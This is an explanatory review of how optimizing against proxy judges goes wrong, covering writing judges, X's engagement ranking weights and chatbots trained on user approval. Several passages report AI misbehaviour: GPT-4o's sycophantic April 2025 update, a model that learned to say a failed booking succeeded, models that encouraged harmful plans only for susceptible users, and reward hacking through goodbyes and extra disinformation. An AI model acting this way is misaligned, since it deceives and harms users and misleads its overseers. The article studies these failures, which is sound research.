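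The models consistently preferred the nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. One highly rated version began: "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Adding such phrases to an argument could also change how the models rated it. After Heilig published an earlier experiment, GPT began calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that OpenAI had trained it to recognize them, which would fix its ratings of his examples but leave its general preference for nonsense in place.

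Heilig tested how models judge writing but didn't train a writer against them. Such training would give the writer an incentive to overuse striking phrases, which are easier to produce than a coherent plot and might score higher with these judges.

A model's ratings of ordinary stories can also agree poorly with people's. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities. It measured agreement by a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the stories in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 for surprise and exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration, which is closely tied to a text's length and level of detail. A model trained to write using such ratings would get a more useful signal about adding detail than about surprising readers,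 although Reddit's voters had often rewarded surprise.

Some judges also favor machine writing in general. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), GPT-4o tended to score model-written texts above human ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed much better with two human raters. *What is Good?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model may rate a passage highly because it recognizes the source. Its literary samples include the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which will have appeared many times in a model's training data. *Literary Language Mashup* (2026), a study of very short fiction, concludes that models can give a useful first assessment but cannot replace human judges.

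The philosopher Henry Shevlin, commenting on Heilig's tests, doubted that people are very different from the GPT models. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) partly supports him. Czech readers' average rating for making sense was 1.61 for modern poems by human authors and 1.71 for nonsense poems by human authors, which was not a significant difference. The readers did rate the nonsense poems as less serious. The first ratings measured sense rather than quality, so they don't show that people rate nonsense highly, the way the GPT models did.

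### Sameness and verbal tics

As with pictures, a judge that scores one story at a time cannot detect a loss of variety. Comparing two stories doesn't solve this, because the reward depends only on which story is better. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, observes that language models cover a much narrower range of meanings than people do, and finds simple, consistent patterns in the short runs of words they use.

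Stories can also repeat the same themes. *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a Hacker News discussion, quotes the writer Gwern, who found that many of the contest's stories could be read as allegories about chatbots, typically about their powerlessness and the case for giving them more autonomy. Most of the contest's judges had not noticed this while reading. The allegories are one reader's interpretation, and nobody has traced them to a particular reward.

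OpenAI traced one of its models' verbal habits to a reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

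OpenAI then compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The developers had wanted playfulness, but the judge had come to favor creature words, a superficial sign of it.

The habit of using creature words spread beyond the Nerdy personality that had been rewarded for it. As these words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. When developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples, they can pass its habits on to models that were never trained with the original reward.

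OpenAI said a single mention of a goblin could be charming, but users and employees who read many answers noticed the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

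## Engagement prediction in recommender systems

The software behind a social media feed chooses among posts that people have already written, much like best-of-n sampling with a few thousand candidates. Its judge predicts engagement, such as whether a particular user will like a post, reply to it or keep looking at it. Users supply the training data for free as they scroll, and the judge can keep learning from their reactions to the posts it has just ranked. Its predictions therefore have a better chance of staying accurate than those of the image judges in earlier sections, which stayed fixed while their generators changed. The weak point of ranking this way is the assumption that people want more of whatever they react to.

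### From predictions to a ranking

For each candidate post, a model estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions. The developers give every action a weight, and the software multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ w_a × P(a | user, post)

Here a is an action such as a like, w_a is its weight, and P is the predicted probability that the user will take that action on seeing the post. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

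Suppose a like counts as 1 point and a reply as 20. An insulting post by a politician the user dislikes has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.60 = 0.62. A friend's holiday photograph has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The insult ranks higher, although the user is about twice as likely to react to the photograph. The two posts would tie if a reply counted as 3.2 points.

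Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement in April 2023, and that platforms run randomized tests to find which version of their ranking keeps users coming back. Developers therefore rely on two proxies. They use predicted engagement to increase retention, and they treat retention as a sign that users are getting what they want.

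### The weights X has published

Twitter (now X) first released ranking code in March 2023. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics found that the code lacked key details, but Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, spotted some weights in an accompanying file. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release, and that platforms often change such weights.

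X published the code for a new recommender system on January 20, 2026. It uses the same type of model as the chatbot Grok and has almost no hand-written rules (PiunikaWeb, 2026). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised further releases every four weeks. X released the working weights on August 13, 2026. The table gives some of those listed by Antipov (2026) in the Russian news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

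| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X's weights multiply the probability that a given viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X's developers clarified this in a note on August 14, after some readers divided the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts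 0.023. Each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is, so readers can't infer either from the weight alone.

X's weighted sum scores each post separately, so the software corrects for repetition afterwards. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the August code, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. A further step penalizes posts that closely resemble others in the selection.

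### Angrier tweets, and whether users wanted them

People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. To separate the algorithm's effect from that choice, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each person. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users and recorded, through their browsers, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting the emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

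The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological ratings.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. GPT-4's answers to the questions about the tweets' content were similar, so the pattern doesn't depend only on partisan readers' interpretations.

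Engagement was a partly useful proxy for what users wanted. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and those tweets made them a little happier as well as angrier. But users wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm, so users' behavior and stated preferences conflict for political tweets.

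Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Their participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey.

### Replies to posts that clash with users' values

People sometimes reply to a post because they object to it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined whether such replies could fill a feed with posts that conflict with what users say they care about (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active X users in the US, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from X's algorithmic "For You" feed, and a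 language model labeled which values each post expressed.

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare these ratings with each person's own ranking of the values. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. It was −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts, so the algorithm had a weak tendency to promote posts expressing values that users cared about less.

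The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

Epstein and colleagues then looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after installing the extension. The table shows how closely the values in the posts participants reacted to matched their own.

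| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of these interactions. But Epstein and colleagues point out that, in Twitter's 2023 documentation, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, half the ratio Allen had found. If every other interaction counted as one like, replies would still supply about two thirds of the total weight. The researchers suggest that this creates a loop in which a user argues with a post, the algorithm learns to predict replies from that user to similar posts, and it then shows the user more of them.

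This explanation fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. The engagement data are also sparse, with 961 interactions by 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the study in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values.

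X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supports the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as writing that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger). He added that in July 2026 X gave that predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He did not explain how X measured this.

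The published code has a smaller boost than Bier described. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a bonus of 15 on top of the usual reply weight of 5, so replies count four times as much. The bonus applies to original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other.

Such a bonus can reverse the order of the two posts in the earlier example. With X's August weights, the insult scores 0.16, or 0.12 after the discount for an account the user doesn't follow. The friend's photograph scores 0.075 without the bonus and 0.15 with it. X still ranks posts by predicted engagement, but it now gives more weight to conversations between people who follow each other.

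### Seven weeks with a different feed

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested how the feed affects its users over time. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov. Of these, 76% were already using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This switched the algorithm on for some participants and off for others, while the rest kept the feed they had.

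In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between those who switched feeds and those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
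| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Switching the algorithm on had modest effects. It moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The change seemed to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on party loyalty, well-being or affective polarization, which is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

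The researchers also compared the first 100 posts in each feed for participants who installed a browser extension. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common.

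Gauthier and colleagues measured the effects of X's ranking but not their causes, so it isn't clear how much of the conservative tilt comes from optimizing engagement. They cite an earlier study that found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement, but users didn't report being more satisfied with their lives.

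### Why Meta's experiments found no political effect

In an experiment during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

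Gauthier and colleagues point out that this matches what happened on X when they switched the algorithm off. They explain that the algorithm has lasting effects because it introduces users to accounts that they then follow, and those accounts keep appearing in a chronological feed. Among participants who began on the chronological feed, some were switched to the algorithm for seven weeks. After the experiment, their chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feed of those who never switched. An experiment that only removes the algorithm would miss an effect that had already happened.

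Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to political posts. Gauthier and colleagues got the same result after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. Followed accounts may also explain only part of the result, since only about 10% of the participants who began on the algorithmic feed followed any conservative account. Opinions may outlast the posts that shaped them. Nobody in the Meta study had the algorithm switched on for the first time, so the study can't show whether that would have had the same effect on Facebook as on X.

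Both experiments also leave out any effect of ranking on what people write. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that ranking teaches people which messages spread and gradually changes the posts available to everyone. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which people adapt to the judge. If this is right, even a chronological feed contains posts written to rank well. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users can't measure this effect, because everyone else keeps writing for the same ranking.

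### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues used their survey, in which each participant rated about 20 tweets, to simulate a ranking based on what participants said they wanted to see. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want to see them. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile to political opponents than the algorithm's selection, and they made readers happier.

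But the new feed was also more of an echo chamber. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because people had rejected tweets that attacked their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

The researchers avoided much of this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents. The resulting feed had much less hostility than either original feed and didn't increase readers' exposure to their own side. Both simulations used a very small pool of tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform could draw on many more posts, including civil ones from the other side that users might welcome.

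The echo-chamber drawback may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues that defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased exposure to the user's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it.

What people want at a given moment can also differ from what they would ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, compared a recommendation algorithm based on what people wanted in the moment with one based on their ideals. People were more likely to choose what the first algorithm recommended, and they enjoyed it more, so a platform that measured only clicks and enjoyment would have picked that algorithm. But those who got recommendations based on their ideals felt that their time had been better spent, and they were more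 willing to pay for the service and use it again.

Stated preferences are hard to use because few people answer surveys. Many platforms therefore train a model to predict the answers and use its predictions in ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that using these predictions can improve retention. Engagement still dominates ranking, partly because engagement data are much more plentiful. A predicted survey answer is also only a proxy.

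### Ranking by chosen values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let users set the weights. A language model labels how strongly a post expresses each of the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues also used. The post's score is still a weighted sum, but of these labels instead of predicted actions. For example, a user can give caring a positive weight and dominance a negative one.

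The researchers ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In the first, they took the weights from each participant's answers to a questionnaire about their values. In the second, participants adjusted controls and watched their own X feed change. They then saw the new ranking beside X's original, without labels, and had to identify which was which.

Participants could tell the new rankings from X's, though this became harder when they had adjusted several values at once. The two rankings had little in common. Across 188 feeds, their average rank correlation was 0.06, which means they put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time.

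This test shows that the controls had a visible effect. It didn't measure whether people were happier with the new feed after weeks of use, or whether their opinions changed. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built this way could become "value echo chambers", in which users see only posts that match their values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that a platform or government could use the technique to impose values.

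### Ranking by agreement across divides

A ranking could instead favor posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 35% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has higher average approval, 40% to 35%. A ranking that uses each post's lower approval figure favors the second, 35% to 10%. Unlike a ranking based on one person's preferences, this one gives a post no advantage for attacking the other side.

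Tests on people have used related measures, such as hostility or civility, instead of counting approval from both groups. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment on X in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts with partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in users' feeds. This changed affective polarization, but switching X's whole algorithm on or off had not. The researchers had targeted the posts most likely to affect polarization.

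Jonathan Stray and colleagues tested a civility ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension used Perspective, a set of models from Google's Jigsaw unit, to score posts and comments for qualities such as reasoning, respect and curiosity, and moved high-scoring ones up. Prosocial Design Network, which describes the test in *Upranking Civility*, lists the method as a way to reduce partisan animosity and rates its confidence in the evidence as "emergent". Civility is easier to score than agreement, but a polite post can still appeal to only one side.

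MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, takes into account whether a post seems constructive. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that an angry post can count as constructive if it helps people relate to each other across a disagreement. More than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026, so there is some demand for it. But these users chose the feed themselves and may already have been tired of arguments.

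Large platforms earn most of their money from advertising, so they have a reason to reject any ranking that makes people leave sooner. But they may lose less than they fear by changing their rankings. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved tweets hostile to political opponents further down people's feeds, and users liked and shared posts as much as before.

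## Engagement and approval as rewards for chatbots

Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes what its users read, so training it on engagement changes the content itself. It also writes for one reader at a time, whose earlier messages often show what they believe, like and worry about. Chatbot developers collect much the same signals as social media platforms, such as whether the user keeps talking, asks for a different reply or taps an emoji.

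### How a conversation becomes a label

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to make these bots more engaging without paying annotators to rank replies. They assumed that people keep chatting when they like what they read. Under one label, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it, so all but the last two replies in a conversation counted. Under another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply, and as good otherwise.

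These labels contain two kinds of error. When a user leaves because their train has arrived, the last replies are labelled dull, but the departure is unrelated to what the bot wrote, so such errors largely average out over many conversations. When a user stays to argue because an insult annoyed them, the insult is labelled engaging, and this error doesn't average out because it depends on the reply.

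The company had 50 million partial conversations to learn from. The researchers trained a small language model as the judge. At each turn the chatbot wrote four replies, and the user saw only the one the judge scored highest (best-of-n sampling). In a 30-day test, separate groups of new users got chatbots with different judges, and one group got a chatbot without a judge. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a judge.

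| What the judge predicted | Conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that conversations grew by up to 70% and that this raised retention by more than 30%. But the version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the 70% figure comes from separate, shorter tests of the judge's settings. In the 30-day test, the judge that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so these two measures of engagement are poor substitutes for each other.

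Irvine and colleagues also tried ratings of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies. About 84% of the ratings were four stars. A judge trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, while one trained to predict ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. The researchers suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones. None of these measures shows whether people were glad a month later that they had spent their time this way.

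### Longer chats and warmer goodbyes

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several such signals using conversations between the public and BlenderBot, a research chatbot. The signals included the length of users' responses and the sentiment and reactions in what users wrote next. Human evaluators found that models trained on these signals gave better replies overall than the originals, but optimizing for conversation length could make replies more controversial or unfriendly, probably because people answer things that annoy them. Optimizing for positive sentiment or reactions could make such replies less common.

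Rewarding positive reactions causes a different problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to predict the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can add to replies from Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 using this judge and two others, for helpfulness and safety. They varied the weight of the heart judge and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

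| Weight of the heart judge | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The model got them by becoming more cheerful and asking about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said goodbye at every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear.

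People often add a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. Goodbyes went along with satisfaction but didn't cause it, so this is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. The judge had looked reliable beforehand, because its average score across ten earlier models not trained to earn hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users gave. It also correctly predicted that the new models would get more hearts. The weakness was treating hearts as a measure of satisfaction.

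Chai's continuation label rewards replies that keep the user in the conversation, while the heart judge often rewarded replies that ended it. Both groups of researchers chose their signal partly because they expected it to correlate with user retention.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy means putting agreement with users or flattery ahead of accuracy or sound judgment. The best-known case in a commercial chatbot followed an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

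OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory, which carries information between conversations, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI gave the favorable test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the model.

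The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account is good evidence for what the company changed, which tests it ran and why it released the model. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative, and OpenAI calls it an early assessment. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It does not compare models trained with and without the ratings, or report how much more sycophantic the model became, so the ratings may have caused most of the problem or only part of it. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes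 makes the effects of sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how much people used the model. If training on ratings had taught the model to please people in the moment, it would have looked best on these measures.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring outputs. Suppose 20% of a model's replies flatter the user, but 40% of its top-scoring replies do. Training the model towards the top scores will make flattery more common, even if the judge gives low scores to most of the replies that flatter.

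### How Meta uses reactions now

Meta has since reported that it keeps predictions of users' reactions out of the reward for one of its largest chat products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, which it measured by breadth (reflecting how regularly people used the characters during a test week) and depth (reflecting how much the active users did). Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

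The main reward came from a judge trained on annotators' choices between replies. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' behavior, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They concluded that these predictions were too easy to exploit as rewards, for several reasons:

- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the judge favors flattery.
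- People rarely give one to a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer, so the judge favors long replies over questions.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, get a different mix of positive and negative reactions from others, so a judge can predict reactions by recognizing the kind of conversation.
- The judge also picks up the user's mood from earlier messages instead of assessing the latest reply.

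Meta still uses predictions of whether users will keep chatting or give a thumbs-up, but only as extra scores when it selects replies to train on. This pushes the model towards replies that people react to, but less than reinforcement learning would.

Models could also be overoptimized for the annotators' choices. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the judge's comparisons on users' conversations. Successful versions typically won 50% to 65%. But in the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The model had also started using far more emojis. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the new version won only 43.7% of comparisons, which could have served as a warning.

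The judge also went out of date quickly. A version trained on data up to September 23, 2024 predicted 60.8% of annotators' choices in that month's live chats but only 50.3%, no better than guessing, in the next batch, collected by October 18. Nie and colleagues retrained the judge as new data arrived.

The paper appeared in March 2026, but the public releases it covers ended in April 2025. Each A/B test lasted a week and measured use, so the gains don't show whether using the characters more was good for people.

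### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience it never talks to would make it less honest. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and told them to stay truthful.

For the social media task, the model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different biographies, and each reader wrote thoughts about the posts and chose one post. The researchers trained the model to produce the posts that most readers chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' thoughts. They then had the models write posts on 1,024 new articles and asked GPT-4o to compare each post with its article and flag disinformation.

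The paper's most quoted result is a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation, from Qwen trained with the simulated readers' thoughts. The 7.5% means that simulated readers preferred the trained model's posts to the original model's 57.5% of the time, rather than the 50% expected in an even contest. It does not measure clicks or shares. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the post said 80.

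By contrast, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after the same training, and its posts won 52.4% of contests. The result also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, Qwen's disinformation rose by 77%. False claims in sales pitches and populist language in campaign statements increased more consistently, with both models and both audiences. The experiments show that training for popularity can make a model less truthful, but not that it always will.

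People checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 examples, 20 for each kind of harm, and agreed with 18 of the 20 verdicts on disinformation in posts. Twenty examples are too few to estimate how often GPT-4o makes mistakes when only a few posts in a hundred are false.

Simulated readers may also reward things that real ones would punish. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and object to invented facts. Real followers can also stop trusting an account that has misled them, but the simulated readers made only a single choice. In El and Zou's one test with people, which used Llama's sales pitches, people chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9% in simulation. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people will like, but El and Zou did not run a similar test for social media posts.

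### Different replies for different users

Unlike a post, which has to appeal to many readers at once, a chatbot can give each user a different answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval would teach a model to single out susceptible people. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but some approved of being encouraged to give in to the temptation. The background given to the model implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

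Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. It still did so when the background did not describe these users as gullible, so it could use other clues. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. These tests don't reproduce the clues that trigger the harmful replies, and harm to one user in fifty would be hard to see in an average over all users.

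In another set of conversations, the chatbot had to book something such as a flight, but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip.

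Williams and colleagues chose the tastes of the susceptible users they simulated. Their results therefore show that training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits such users if they exist, but not how many real people would reward harmful advice. When they optimized over conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than optimizing over shorter ones, so the experiments provide little evidence about a chatbot that adapts to someone over months.

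They argue that users' ratings are easier to exploit than those of paid annotators. A model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will score its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. A user's rating comes from the person whose messages the model has just read, so the model can also exploit weaknesses specific to that user.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper for ICLR 2026, trains models with a judge that considers a user's long-term history, and reports better personalization and instruction-following. But the same history could help a model work out which users will approve of a bad answer.

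In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this conflict in 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Automated tools flagged conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgments or important personal decisions to the model. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

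In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who rate a draft before sending it can't take that regret into account. On invented prompts, even a judge trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the riskier of two replies.

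These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and they don't show that training on approval caused the conversations. Sharma and colleagues also can't tell whether people approved because they overlooked the later downsides or because they sincerely wanted someone else to decide.

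## Why optimization finds a judge's errors

The optimizers in the earlier sections all searched for high scores, not for errors in a judge. But an output can get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so selecting on the score selects for errors in the output's favor as well as for quality.

### Selection under error

Suppose a judge's score is an output's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the top score among 1,000 outputs averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

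Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that score is real. When both means are zero, it is:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

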